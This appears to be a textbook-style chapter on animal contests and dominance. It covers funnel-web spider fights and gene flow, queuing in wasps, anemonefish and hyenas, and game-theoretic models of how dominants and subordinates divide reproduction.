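If the level of threat explains the effect, animals should attack neighbours more than strangers wherever neighbours can do more harm, a pattern called the nasty neighbour effect. *Dear enemies or nasty neighbors* (Christensen and Radford, 2018) contrasts two group-living animals. Green woodhoopoes, African birds that defend their territories with group choruses, respond less to neighbours' choruses than to strangers'. A neighbouring group that wins a dispute feeds and inspects roosting holes for a while and then goes home, but strangers have permanently taken over territories. Banded mongooses react more strongly to a neighbour's scent than to a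 stranger's. Neighbouring packs may kill residents and take their land, whereas strangers are usually small parties of one sex that the residents outnumber.

The nasty neighbour effect can occur without group living, though some biologists think it is more common in species that live in groups, because groups compete intensely with those next to them. *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity* found the effect in an African mouse that forages alone. Neighbouring males father young in each other's territories, which gives a male good reason to attack his neighbours.

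*Stranger danger* (Werba, Stuckert and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 138 studies of 105 species in eight classes of animals. It found that the dear enemy effect is common, but could not determine what causes it. The first literature search used the phrase "dear enemy", which may have favoured studies that found the effect. *Frenemies in Fur* (von Schmalensee, Stefánsson and colleagues) reviewed 63 studies of 48 mammal species. The University of Iceland's *Can mink be friendly* reports that several of these species showed both the dear enemy effect and the nasty neighbour effect, under different conditions.

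Crowding may be one such condition. Christensen and Radford describe orange-crowned warblers that reacted more strongly to neighbours in a densely settled population and more strongly to strangers in a sparser one. They suggest that woodhoopoe populations might differ in the same way. In South Africa, where the playback experiments took place, territories lie in a line along rivers, and most groups have one neighbour at each end. In Kenya's open woodland, a group may have several neighbours, and these may be more hostile.

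## Funnel-web spiders in poor and rich habitats

Biologists have compared two populations of the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta* in more detail than they have the woodhoopoes. They estimated what a fight is worth in each place and then checked whether the spiders behave accordingly. This is the species in which gluing on a lead weight could turn a likely loser into a winner. It is about 17 mm long and lives mostly in dry parts of the western United States and Mexico. The spider builds a sheet of silk on the ground, with a funnel leading into a crevice or a clump of grass. It waits at the mouth of the funnel and runs out when an insect lands on the sheet. How much it eats depends heavily on where its web is, so spiders fight over sites and often take over webs that others have built.

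The zoologist Susan Riechert studied two populations of funnel-web spiders, one in a desert grassland in New Mexico and one in a strip of woodland along a permanent stream in Arizona. In the grassland, extreme temperatures limit foraging to about 525 minutes a day, and about 27 mg of prey is available daily. In the woodland, trees moderate the temperature, so spiders can forage for about 660 minutes a day, and about 80 mg of prey is available daily. Good web sites are scarce in the grassland and common by the stream, but birds catch far more spiders in the woodland.

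### Disputes over a web

In the 1970s Riechert staged disputes between a resident female and a visiting one at natural web sites. She recorded 33 actions and classed most of them as locating the rival, signaling, threatening or making physical contact. Energy use and risk of injury increase in that order.

A much heavier spider usually won, but if the weights were close, the resident had the advantage. A spider with a large weight advantage tended to go straight to threats and contact. A much smaller visitor tended to leave at once, while a much smaller resident answered escalation with escalation, like Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator. Disputes that the resident lost used markedly more energy than those it won. Both results would make sense if residents have more to lose.

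### Counting in eggs

In 1988 Peter Hammerstein and Riechert used field data from both populations to estimate payoffs in expected eggs. Eggs are a better measure of fitness than the calories in the sunbird studies, because this spider lives only a year and a female's success depends largely on the eggs she lays. A site with more prey lets her grow larger. Fighting can injure her and exposes her to birds while she is out on the sheet. The energy she uses in the fight turned out to matter little.

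A simplified calculation with made-up figures shows why the two habitats should favour different behaviour. Let W be the number of eggs a female can expect to lay if she holds the disputed site, and L the number if she has to go elsewhere. Suppose that her rival is equally strong and will not back down. If she escalates, she is killed with probability *d*, by the rival or by a bird, and otherwise she wins half the time. Escalating is better than leaving if

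(1 − *d*)(W + L)/2 > L, or *d* < (W − L)/(W + L)

Let W be 100 eggs in both habitats. In the grassland, where the alternatives are poor, L might be 20, and escalating is worthwhile unless the risk of death is above 67%. In the woodland by the stream, L might be 90, and escalating is no longer worthwhile once the risk is just over 5%. The site is worth the same in both places, but a woodland spider loses much less by leaving, and birds make it more dangerous to stay and fight there.

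Hammerstein and Riechert's analysis predicted that spiders would escalate fights where competition for sites is strong. In the woodland, it predicted that the smaller spider would withdraw and the larger would only display, by vibrating the web or giving visual signals.

Riechert's later study, *Investigation of potential gene flow limitation of behavioral adaptation* (1993), compared both populations with spiders from three drier habitats near the Arizona stream. She paired spiders of equal weight, so that size could not decide the contest, and recorded whether the web's owner withdrew, only displayed or escalated. She also offered spiders prey that gave either a lot or a little energy for the effort of catching it.

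| Habitat | Contests | Owners that escalated | Profitable prey attacked | Unprofitable prey attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert scrub, Arizona | 34 | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| Desert grassland, New Mexico | 23 | 77% | 91% | 77% |
| Desert stream bed, Arizona | 42 | 68% | 77% | 62% |
| Evergreen woodland, Arizona | 42 | 68% | 88% | 89% |
| Streamside woodland, Arizona | 73 | 43% | 51% | 55% |

The streamside spiders escalated less often than those in every other habitat, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. The four dry habitats did not differ reliably from one another. The theory correctly predicted the direction of the difference, but the 43% escalation rate in the woodland is far from the near absence of escalation it predicted there.

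### Raised in the laboratory

The spiders in both habitats could be following the same conditional strategy, such as "fight hard if food is short", or they could have inherited different strategies. To find out, researchers have to raise spiders from both populations under the same conditions.

In *Genetically-based variation between two spider populations in foraging behavior*, Hedrick and Riechert measured how quickly spiders attacked an insect on their webs. In the field, grassland spiders took 2.6 seconds on average to reach a cricket, and woodland spiders took 55. The researchers then collected pregnant females from both places, raised their young on identical diets and tested the young with crickets over eight weeks. Grassland spiders averaged 3.9 seconds and woodland spiders 56. The researchers counted spiders that never attacked as taking six minutes, but the difference remained when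 they left those spiders out (3.9 seconds against 34.5). Neither age nor a few days' difference in feeding had a measurable effect.

A mother's diet in the wild might still have affected her young through the yolk of her eggs, so Hedrick and Riechert bred a second generation from mothers raised in the laboratory. In this generation, the grassland spiders took 1.1 seconds on average to attack and the woodland spiders took 30.7, so the difference is probably genetic.

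This experiment measured attacks on prey. In 1984, Maynard Smith and Riechert compared pure and hybrid lines and showed that the difference in fighting between spiders is also inherited. Their later work suggested that the genes that affect fighting also determine the size of a spider's territory. Other animals show similar differences, including Japanese freshwater sticklebacks. *QTL‐Based Evidence of Population Genetic Divergence in Male Territorial Aggressiveness* reports that wild males from one population bit and charged rivals more than males from another, and that the difference persisted in fish raised under the same conditions.

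Funnel-web spiders inherit a rule for fighting that depends on the rival's weight and on who owns the web, but it does not seem to adjust much to how rich the habitat is. A woodland spider moved to the grassland would probably remain slow to attack and reluctant to fight, although sites there are worth fighting for. Its descendants could become fiercer only over generations, as the fiercer ones left more young.

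### Too aggressive for the woodland

The streamside spiders also depart from their predicted behaviour in ways other than fighting. With so much prey, they should defend only the web itself, but they hold larger territories. They should attack only profitable prey, since every trip onto the sheet exposes them to birds, but they attacked profitable and unprofitable prey about equally often, as the table shows. They retreat from signs of a predator more readily than spiders from dry habitats, but individuals vary much more than expected. In each case, the population behaves like a mixture of spiders suited to the woodland and spiders suited to the desert.

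Riechert considered several explanations for the misfit. A recent change in the habitat is unlikely to be the cause, because the springs that feed the stream have existed for hundreds of years. Payoffs that fluctuate too much for the spiders to adapt are also an unlikely cause, because she had studied the population since 1969 without seeing significant changes in the food supply, and the misfit was the same in droughts and wet years. Sexual selection can favour traits that are otherwise harmful, such as oversized antlers, but in this species males that gain more weight on their territories also do better at mating, so sexual selection works in the same direction as natural selection.

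The remaining explanation was gene flow, the movement of genes between populations through migration and breeding. The streamside woodland is only about 50 m wide and borders dry slopes where the spiders are aggressive. If enough of those spiders move into the woodland and breed, they could keep reintroducing the aggression that selection removes.

Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 40% of young woodland spiders are aggressive, that they leave half as many offspring as timid ones, and that offspring behave like their parents. In the next generation, 25% would be aggressive. But if immigrants from the slopes, all of them aggressive, make up a fifth of that generation, the share goes back up to 40%. If immigrants make up a fraction *m* of each generation and aggressive spiders leave a fraction *s* fewer offspring, the share of aggressive spiders settles at *m*/*s*, as long as *m* is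 smaller than *s*. Selection against aggression then continues in every generation, but the share of aggressive spiders stays the same. Riechert compared this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place.

### Testing for gene flow

Riechert first looked for evidence of gene flow by comparing variants of the spiders' enzymes, which reflect genetic differences. She sampled at least 20 females from each of five local populations. The populations differed little, which is consistent with about five immigrants breeding in each population per generation. Estimates of gene flow were higher for populations closer to the stream.

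This shows that the populations have mixed, at least in the past, but not that they mix enough to counteract selection. Five immigrants a generation are enough to keep populations from drifting apart by chance. But in a population of 1,000 they would make up only 0.5%, and if aggressive spiders left half as many offspring as the others, only about 1% of the population would be aggressive. Gene flow could explain the misfit only if large numbers of immigrants arrived.

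To find out how many spiders cross, Riechert set up low metal fences with traps along both sides, in the streamside woodland, on the slopes and along the border between them. She ran them for five weeks in summer, when males travel in search of mates. Of the 19 spiders she caught from the slopes, 8 were moving into the woodland, while only 1 of the 30 woodland spiders was moving to the slopes. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. More than half of all the spiders she trapped were adult males, which could bring genes from the slopes by mating with woodland females. She did not know how many of the arrivals bred.

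She then ran an experiment in the woodland. She fenced eight plots of 4 square metres with metal walls, cleared the plants around them so that spiders could not climb in, and removed the spiders already there. She put 76 newly hatched spiders from the same ten woodland egg cases into each plot, so all eight started with the same mix of families. She covered four plots with netting to keep birds out and left the other four open.

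After six months, the plots with netting had an average of 19 spiders and the open plots had about 11. Riechert tested the survivors by puffing air at their webs with a rubber bulb to imitate an approaching bird. Spiders from the open plots took longer to come back out and resume foraging. She also staged 20 contests between spiders of equal weight, one from each kind of plot, and the spiders that had lived under netting won about three quarters of them.

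The following spring she collected the survivors' young as they hatched and raised them in the laboratory, so they had never met a bird. Spiders from the open plots took at least 2.7 times as long to resume foraging as those from any plot with netting, and they lost 12 of 14 contests. Riechert concluded that a single generation of predation, without immigration, had shifted the population towards the behaviour the theory predicted.

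The shift could happen so quickly because the hatchlings already varied in boldness and no new mutation was needed. Birds removed more of the bold spiders, and the fences kept others from replacing them. Boldness towards predators and aggression towards rivals go together in this species, so removing the boldest spiders also changed the contests, even though birds do not select directly for losing fights.

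The evidence from the second generation is weaker than it appears from the figures. Three of the four open plots produced no young, so every young spider from an open plot came from the same enclosure, and chance differences in which families survived there could have affected the result. These spiders' mothers had lived with birds, and the experiment did not include a second laboratory generation, so it cannot rule out an effect of the mothers' experience.

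A larger gap in the design is that Riechert kept immigrants out of all eight plots, so the experiment tested the effect of birds but not of gene flow. It shows that birds can quickly make a closed population more timid, but not that immigrants normally prevent this. Four more plots, open to both birds and spiders from the slopes, would have tested that directly.

The best evidence on this point comes from another population Riechert studied, which also has plenty of food and many birds but is too far from dry habitat to receive immigrants from it. Those spiders behave as the theory predicts. This is only one population, and it may differ from the streamside spiders in other ways, but it shows that the species can evolve the predicted behaviour. It also makes it less likely that the streamside spiders seem too aggressive only because Hammerstein and Riechert misjudged what fighting is worth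 in that habitat.

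## Subordinates that wait their turn

Wasps on one nest or hyenas in one clan meet the same rivals every day, whereas two funnel-web spiders that dispute a web may never meet again. Animals that live in groups can therefore learn something from past fights about how the next would go. In many such groups, fights are common when animals first come together and then become rare, because one of each pair starts to give way as soon as the other approaches. The animal that regularly gets its way is called the dominant, and the one that yields is the subordinate. When these relationships rank a whole group, biologists call the ranking a dominance hierarchy.

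Vizer, Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity associated with adoption of social roles in clown anemonefish*, watched such relationships form in small reef fish that live in groups inside sea anemones. They housed 30 pairs of young fish, matched for size and age, and kept 30 more fish alone. Over five weeks, chases and bites declined as one fish in each pair outgrew the other. The dominant fish grew about twice as much as the subordinates, though this difference is partly a matter of definition, because the researchers classed whichever fish ended up larger as dominant. The subordinates grew about as much as the solitary fish, so the gap seems to have opened because the dominant fish sped up their growth rather than because the subordinates slowed theirs.

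A fight can also affect later contests with other opponents. Winners tend to keep winning and losers to keep losing, which biologists call winner and loser effects. These effects make sense if an animal has to learn how strong it is. Suppose a young animal starts with no idea of its chances. After *m* wins and *n* losses, its best estimate of its chance of winning is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 2). Losing its first fight lowers the estimate from 50% to 33%. After ten wins and ten losses, one more loss lowers it only from 50% to 48%. If learning is the cause, the effects should be strongest in inexperienced animals.

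### Sharing, fighting or yielding

Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, put this kind of learning into a model of two animals that meet again and again. In each of 1,000 rounds they play Hawk or Dove for a prize worth 1, and later rounds count slightly less than earlier ones. One animal may be stronger, as in Maynard Smith and Parker's model, but here fighting has a cost for the winner (*c*<sub>W</sub>) as well as for the loser (*c*<sub>L</sub>). An animal that wins a fraction *p* of fights can expect a fight to bring it

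*p*(1 − *c*<sub>W</sub>) − (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>L</sub>

As in a single contest, the weaker animal should yield if this is negative. If it is positive, the weaker animal can credibly threaten to fight back when attacked. The threat protects its half of the prize only if the stronger animal expects to gain less from fighting than from sharing.

Hall and colleagues first assumed that both animals know *p*, and ran a computer tournament between sixteen strategies at three levels of *c*<sub>L</sub>, with *c*<sub>W</sub> fixed at 0.1. Only one strategy was an ESS at all three levels. It follows the reasoning above, and where both animals do better by sharing, it plays Tit for Tat, starting with Dove and then copying its opponent's last move. When both animals use this strategy, the outcome depends on how often the stronger one would win.

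| Cost of losing a fight | They share if the stronger wins | They fight every time if the stronger wins | The weaker always yields if the stronger wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | up to 64% of fights | 64% to 82% | more than 82% |
| 0.6 | up to 60% | never | more than 60% |
| 1.2 | never | never | any majority |

Sharing is therefore stable only between animals of similar strength whose fights do little harm, and dominance is stable in almost all other cases. As in the simple Hawk–Dove game, milder fights can leave the animals worse off. Their average total payoff was 99.3 at the two higher costs of losing, but 87.5 when the cost was 0.2, because some pairs never stopped fighting.

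Hall and colleagues then assumed that the animals can learn their relative strength only by fighting. The most successful strategies began by attacking in every round and changed only after enough defeats. Some of these strategies started as if the animal had already won several fights. This optimism makes weak animals fight longer than they should, but it keeps strong ones from giving up after an unlucky start.

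In a pair where one animal would win 70% of fights and losing costs 1.2, each should yield once it thinks it is the weaker. If both start without optimism, the loser of the first fight yields for good, and in 30% of pairs that is the stronger animal. If both start as though they had already won four fights, they keep fighting until one is five wins ahead. This takes about 12 fights on average and leaves the stronger animal subordinate in only 1.4% of pairs. Two equal animals would need about 25 fights. Even 25 fights are worthwhile if the winner can then take the prize unopposed for hundreds of rounds. But when losing was costly, the most optimistic strategies did worse than moderately optimistic ones.

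Learning fails in some populations. Some animals in the tournament shared until their opponent attacked once, and then attacked it in every later round. In a population of these animals, a newcomer that started fights to learn how strong it was did very badly, even if it was strong.

### The arithmetic of waiting

In this model, strength never changes, so a subordinate stays subordinate. In a real group, the dominant eventually dies, and a subordinate may take its place. Biologists call it queuing when subordinates move up in a fairly fixed order as those ahead of them die or leave.

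Cant, Llop and Field (2006), in *Individual Variation in Social Aggression and the Probability of Inheritance*, worked out when queuing is better than fighting. Suppose that only the first animal in the queue breeds and that all have the same life expectancy. The animal in place *i* inherits if it outlives the *i* − 1 animals ahead of it. All *i* animals are equally likely to live longest, so its chance of inheriting is 1/*i*. If the top place is worth *g* offspring, waiting is worth *g*/*i*.

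The animal can fight the one directly ahead instead of waiting. Suppose the loser dies and the winner moves up one place. If the animal's probability of winning is *f*, fighting is worth *fg*/(*i* − 1), so an animal with no relatives in the group should fight only if *f* is greater than (*i* − 1)/*i*. The table shows the result for a top place worth 60 offspring.

| Place in the queue | Offspring expected from waiting | Offspring expected from fighting at even odds | Chance of winning that makes fighting worthwhile |
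|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 30 | 30 | over 50% |
| Third | 20 | 15 | over 67% |
| Fourth | 15 | 10 | over 75% |
| Fifth | 12 | 7.5 | over 80% |

Fighting is less attractive when it means killing a relative. Among half-sisters, the second animal would need a 67% chance of winning for a fight to be worthwhile. An animal can also leave. If it has a 30% chance of finding an equally good breeding place elsewhere, leaving is worth 18 offspring on average, and the fourth and fifth animals should go. If predators cut that chance to 10%, all of them should stay.

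Challenging is worthwhile at much lower odds if a losing challenger survives and keeps its old place. Suppose the only penalty for challenging is that the top place becomes worth 55 to the challenger instead of 60. The second animal in the queue should then attack if it has more than a 9% chance of winning, and the fifth if it has more than a 36% chance. A queue of roughly equal animals can therefore stay peaceful only if a failed challenge carries a heavy penalty.

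The time left in the season also affects whether a subordinate should fight. Suppose only the animal in charge at the end of the season breeds, and animals live another 50 days on average. With 50 days left, the subordinate in an unrelated pair should risk a fatal fight only if it has more than a 63% chance of winning. With 10 days left, a chance above 18% is enough, because the dominant animal will probably survive until the end if the subordinate waits.

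### Paper wasps

Cant and colleagues tested the theory on the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* in southern Spain, where groups of up to ten females start nests together in spring. One female lays most of the eggs, and the others do most of the work. The model implies that aggression should be greatest near the front of the queue, where moving up one place is worth the most, and should increase as the season nears its end.

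Researchers filmed 29 nests with 113 wasps for about three hours each. They then repeatedly removed the dominant wasp from each nest and watched which one took over, to find the order of the queue. As predicted, wasps near the front were more aggressive, mostly towards the wasp directly ahead or behind, and aggression increased through the season. Larger groups were not more aggressive, although they were expected to be because their top place is worth more. Body size predicted neither a wasp's aggression nor its place in the queue.

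Aggressive wasps might simply reach the front more often. To check this, Cant and colleagues filmed 12 nests again after the first removal. The wasps that had moved from second place to first were much more aggressive towards the next in line than they had been before, and more aggressive than dominants on undisturbed nests. Rank therefore affects aggression, at least after a sudden promotion. The evidence for the arithmetic is less direct, because the arithmetic is about dangerous fights and the wasps mostly darted, lunged and pushed. Serious fights are so rare on undisturbed nests that they had to be provoked for the experiment in *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp*, by removing 50 dominant wasps for four days and then releasing them near their old nests.

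### Fish that stay small

Clown anemonefish queue to breed in order of size. The largest fish in an anemone is the breeding female, the second largest is the breeding male, and up to four smaller fish do not breed. If the female dies, the male changes sex and the largest non-breeder becomes the new male. The fish in a group are unrelated, so non-breeders can't benefit by helping relatives breed.

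Branconi, Barbasch and colleagues (2020), in *Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies*, tested why non-breeders neither leave nor fight. They placed a second anemone half a metre from each of 32 groups in Papua New Guinea. Half of these anemones were empty, and half contained only a breeding male. Only one non-breeder moved. The researchers then moved the non-breeders into the second anemone. From half a metre away, 22 of the 32 swam home, but from 5 metres none did. Anemones on the reef are usually tens of metres apart, and clownfish swim poorly and predators catch them easily. Some fish may also have failed to find the way back. Either problem would make leaving a bad choice.

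To study fighting, Branconi and colleagues replaced the largest non-breeder in 16 groups with a stranger. Non-breeders are normally about 80% as long as the fish directly ahead of them. The residents expelled 3 of 16 strangers that were below this size and 12 of 16 that were above it. Of the 15 expelled fish, 8 had vanished by the next day. Branconi and colleagues inferred from each expulsion that the newcomer had fought for a breeding place, but the residents may have attacked large strangers that had not challenged anyone. The experiment is stronger evidence that outgrowing one's place is dangerous than that larger fish choose to fight.

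Coral-dwelling gobies give clearer evidence that subordinates respond to this danger. Wong, Buston and colleagues (2007), in *The threat of punishment enforces peaceful cooperation and stabilizes queues*, paired gobies of different sizes in the laboratory. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, reports that the larger fish tolerated a much smaller one but expelled one that was closer to it in size than gobies in natural groups are to each other. The largest subordinates often drove out the dominant, so expelling them made sense. In a second experiment, with whole groups, subordinates stopped eating as they approached the size at which expulsion becomes likely.

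Cant argued that this threat works partly because a fish that has grown too large cannot easily shrink again. This is less certain for clownfish, because *Individual clown anemonefish shrink to survive heat stress and social conflict* showed that they can shrink during a marine heatwave. The size at which they tended to shrink depended on rank, and was smaller for breeding males than for breeding females.

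### Hyenas and queue-jumpers

Immigrant male spotted hyenas queue for rank in order of arrival. A cub takes the rank just below its mother's, and a male that stays in his clan keeps that rank. About 85% of males leave before they breed, according to *The legacy of privilege*, and join another clan at the bottom of its hierarchy. *The Effect of Social Rank on Reproductive Traits Depends on Rank Metric* gives their average age at departure as three and a half years. An immigrant moves up only when a male that arrived earlier dies or leaves. He ranks below every adult male born in the clan, but immigrants have an advantage in breeding. Leaving also prevents mating with close relatives.

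Female hyenas control mating completely, so a male cannot gain a mate just by beating his rivals. This probably makes queue-jumping less valuable. Males still fight, partly to keep newcomers out of the clan, which protects their own chances of fathering cubs.

Elsewhere, strong males often do not wait. A male savannah baboon in his prime may fight for a high rank soon after he joins a troop, and two lower-ranking males sometimes work together to take a fertile female from a stronger male. In *Determinants of immigration strategies in male crested macaques (Macaca nigra)*, 24 of the 40 immigrant males whose new rank could be determined reached one of the top three places. When several males arrived within a few weeks, the first to arrive always reached the top three.

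Most systems combine queuing with other ways of gaining rank. Among the female chimpanzees in *Chimpanzee females queue but males compete for social status*, no pair permanently swapped ranks after both had entered the hierarchy, so a female rose only as the group's membership changed. But in 69% of entries, the newcomer started above at least one female already in the hierarchy. Daughters who grew up in the group and whose mothers were still there jumped the queue most often and moved furthest ahead.

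Allies can also upset an established order. Hyena coalitions usually reinforce the hierarchy, but PBS's *For Hyenas, Climbing the Social Ladder is Easier with Friends* describes how Waffles, the lowest-ranking female in her clan, rose in rank even though she was neither large nor strong. A contest model like the one for queues would treat an ally as an increase in *f*, the chance of winning. In *Escalated conflict in a social hierarchy*, Cant, English and colleagues write that subordinates should also fight if they are relatively strong, are not closely related to the dominant, get little chance to breed, and belong to a productive group.

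### Patience and threat

A subordinate may wait because it expects fewer offspring from fighting, or because the dominant would punish it for preparing to fight. In the earlier example, the third animal expects 20 offspring if it waits and 15 if it fights an equal, so it waits even if nobody threatens it. Suppose it could grow until it had an 80% chance of winning. Fighting would then be worth 24 offspring, and it should grow and attack. But if the animal ahead expels it as soon as it starts to catch up, and only one expelled animal in ten finds another place to breed, growing is worth 6. It then does best to stay small and expect 20, though without the threat it could have expected 24.

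The threat is credible because the dominant gains by carrying it out before its rival becomes dangerous. Cant contrasts this with a kidnapper who threatens to kill a hostage but would gain nothing by doing so if the ransom went unpaid. Few animals can commit themselves to a threat they would gain nothing by carrying out.

Both cases look equally peaceful to an observer, so Cant recommends breaking the rules experimentally to see whether punishment follows. A 2026 study of three anemonefish species, *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection*, did this by preventing subordinates from helping. In two of the species, subordinates then received more aggression. Some subordinates also made more submissive displays or spent more time tending the anemone, as expected if they must help to stay.

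In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, the dominant female smears a challenger with a chemical, and other workers then seize the marked ant and hold it down. Cant thinks that punishment deters best when it is severe, hard to undo and reliably aimed at the offender. Dominant female banded mongooses drive out subordinate females to limit how many breed, but the evicted females can often return, and some were not breeding in the first place. Consistent with Cant's view, subordinate females do not hold back from breeding to avoid eviction.

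## How dominants and subordinates divide reproduction

Some subordinates breed without becoming dominant. In dwarf mongoose packs, a dominant pair produces most of the young, but Reeve, Emlen and Keller report in *Reproductive sharing in animal societies* (1998) that 13% of subordinate females have litters and that subordinate males father 24% of the young. Biologists call this unequal division of breeding reproductive skew. It is high when one or two animals do nearly all the breeding and low when group members breed about equally.

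A subordinate's litter takes food and care that could have gone to the dominant's own young, so the dominant would seem to gain by preventing subordinates from breeding. Biologists have proposed two explanations for why some subordinates still breed. The dominant may allow some breeding because it gets something in return, or it may be unable to stop it.

### Paying a subordinate to stay

Clutton-Brock (1998) gave the name "concession" theory to the idea that dominants let subordinates breed to keep them in the group. Suppose a dominant alone produces 1 unit of offspring, a pair produces *k* in total, and a subordinate that leaves produces *x*. Their relatedness, *r*, is how much one animal's offspring count towards the other's fitness, relative to the other's own offspring. It is 0 for unrelated animals and 0.5 for full siblings in most species.

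If the subordinate gets a share *p* of the pair's young, it has *pk* offspring of its own and the dominant has (1 − *p*)*k*, each worth *r* to the subordinate. If it leaves, it has *x* offspring and the dominant has 1. Staying is at least as good as leaving if

*pk* + *r*(1 − *p*)*k* ≥ *x* + *r*

which gives

*p* ≥ (*x* − *r*(*k* − 1)) / (*k*(1 − *r*))

The numerator is what the subordinate gives up by staying, *x*, minus what it gains from the extra young its help allows its relative to raise. The denominator contains 1 − *r* because the subordinate gains only that much more from a young animal of its own than from one of the dominant's.

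Suppose a group produces 1.5 times as many young as the dominant would alone (*k* = 1.5), and a subordinate that left would produce 0.4 times as many (*x* = 0.4). An unrelated subordinate then needs 0.4/1.5, or about 27%, of the group's young to stay. The dominant keeps 1.1, more than the 1 it would produce alone. A sibling needs only 0.15/0.75, or 20%. If a sibling could produce less than 0.25 by leaving, it should stay and help without breeding. If *x* were above 0.5, the dominant would do better alone than by giving up enough young to keep a helper, whatever their relatedness. The model predicts higher skew where group members are closer relatives, where helpers add more, and where breeding alone is harder.

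The subordinate might also fight for the whole site. Suppose it would win a fight to the death with probability *f*, and the winner would then breed alone and produce 1. To make peace worthwhile, the dominant has to offer a share of at least (*f* − *r*(*k* − 1 + *f*)) / (*k*(1 − *r*)). Biologists call this share a peace incentive, and the share that stops a subordinate from leaving a staying incentive. Between unrelated animals the peace incentive is *f*/*k*, so a subordinate with a 45% chance of winning needs 30% of the young, compared with the 27% that would stop it from leaving. The peace incentive is larger than the staying incentive only if *f* is greater than *x*/(1 − *r*). This threshold is 0.4 for unrelated animals and 0.8 for siblings, so a sibling that is weaker than the dominant never needs a peace incentive.

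The restraint model, which Johnstone and Cant published in 1999, reverses the roles. The subordinate controls how much it breeds, but the dominant can evict it. The subordinate should then take as much as it can without making eviction worthwhile, which is

*p* = (*k* − 1 − *rx*) / (*k*(1 − *r*))

With the same figures, an unrelated subordinate can take 33% and a sibling 40%. The dominant tolerates more from a sibling because the sibling's young partly benefit the dominant too, and eviction would reduce their number. The concession and restraint models are both called transactional because in each, one animal gives up some reproduction in return for the other's cooperation, and the bargain itself uses up no resources.

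### When neither side has control

Reeve and colleagues proposed an alternative, the tug-of-war model, in which each animal diverts part of the group's resources from raising young to enlarging its own share of the offspring, for instance by fighting over the chance to lay eggs. If the dominant diverts a fraction *u* and the subordinate a fraction *v*, the group produces a fraction 1 − *u* − *v* of what it could have. The dominant gets a share *u*/(*u* + *bv*) of that, where *b* is how effective the subordinate's effort is compared with the dominant's.

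At the ESS, two unrelated animals together waste exactly half of what the group could produce, however unequal they are. If *b* is 0.25, the subordinate uses a third of the group's resources to compete and gets a third of the young, while the dominant uses a sixth and gets two thirds. The weaker animal competes harder because it has fewer young to lose when the total falls.

The table compares the three models for *k* = 1.5, *x* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.25. Full sisters in ants, bees and wasps have a relatedness of 0.75.

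| Relatedness | Subordinate's share, concession | Subordinate's share, restraint | Subordinate's share, tug-of-war | Output wasted in the tug-of-war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 24% | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 26% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 7% | 53% | 23% | 9% |

In a tug-of-war, relatives waste much less effort than unrelated animals, but they divide the young in much the same way, because the dominant and the subordinate both compete less. In another version of the model, in which the subordinate controls fewer resources but uses them just as effectively, closer relatives share the young equally, or more equally than distant relatives do. Reeve and colleagues expected aggression to decrease with relatedness in a tug-of-war. Under concessions, they expected it to increase with relatedness, because a subordinate with a small share has more to gain by testing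 the dominant.

The original tug-of-war model ignores the option of leaving. In it, an unrelated pair that could produce 1.5 would end up with 0.75 between them, less than the dominant could produce alone. With *b* at 0.25, the pair would have to be able to produce 3 for the dominant to do as well in the group as on its own. In a later version by Cant and Johnstone, the animal with more to lose from a break-up competes less, to keep the other in the group.

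### Tests in birds, wasps and bees

Early evidence supported the concessions model. In all eleven comparisons that Reeve and colleagues made among group-breeding birds, six within a species and five between species, skew was higher when potential breeders were more closely related. Male lions share matings more equally in coalitions of unrelated males than in coalitions of siblings. Among dwarf mongooses, the few subordinates that breed are those least related to the dominants, and their share of reproduction is close to the staying incentive.

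Many of the bird comparisons, however, are between families of parents with grown offspring and groups of unrelated adults. A daughter living with both her parents is as closely related to their next chicks as she would be to her own, so she gains nothing by competing with her mother. The tug-of-war model therefore predicts high skew in these families too. The lion comparisons are better evidence because they involve animals that are equally related to each other's young.

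Nests taken over by a parasite allow a sharper test of the two models. Females of the wasp *Polistes semenowi* invade nests of *Polistes dominulus*, the paper wasp whose queues Cant and colleagues studied, replace the dominant, and rely on the remaining wasps to raise their young. *Using social parasitism to test reproductive skew models* (Green, Cant and Field, 2014) compared 30 invaded nests in southern Spain with 30 ordinary ones. On the ordinary nests, the median relatedness between the dominant and her subordinates was 0.70. A parasite is unrelated to the subordinates, so under the concessions model she should leave them more eggs to lay than an ordinary dominant would. But she is usually larger and has thicker jaws, so under the tug-of-war model she should leave them fewer.

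Genetic tests on about ten eggs from each nest showed that parasites had laid 96% of the eggs tested from invaded nests, and dominants had laid 90% of those from ordinary nests. The parasite was the only mother on 26 of the 30 invaded nests, and the dominant was the only mother on 20 of the 30 ordinary ones. Of the subordinates, 76% had at least one developed egg in their ovaries, so they had not given up on breeding.

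The difference is small, and without one unusual nest among the ordinary ones it could have been due to chance, so the result is clearer evidence against concessions than for a tug-of-war. If these wasps had almost nothing to gain by leaving so late in the spring, even an unrelated parasite would have needed to concede almost nothing to keep them. But then the ordinary dominants, whose subordinates were mostly close relatives, would have had no reason to concede 10%.

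In experiments on the bee *Exoneura nigrescens*, Langer, Hogendoorn and Keller (2004) varied the relatedness of nestmates, the productivity of the colony and the prospects of breeding alone. *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* (Nonacs and Hager, 2011) summarises the results. Closer relatives shared reproduction more equally, the opposite of what the concession model predicts. Neither productivity nor the prospects of breeding alone affected the split, although the model predicts that both should. The comparisons used between 16 and 29 colonies, so they could have missed modest effects.

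The restraint model also failed a direct test in banded mongooses, whose subordinate females breed despite the threat of eviction. Cant, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)*, found that dominant females reproduce less successfully when subordinates breed, so they have the reason to evict that the model assumes.

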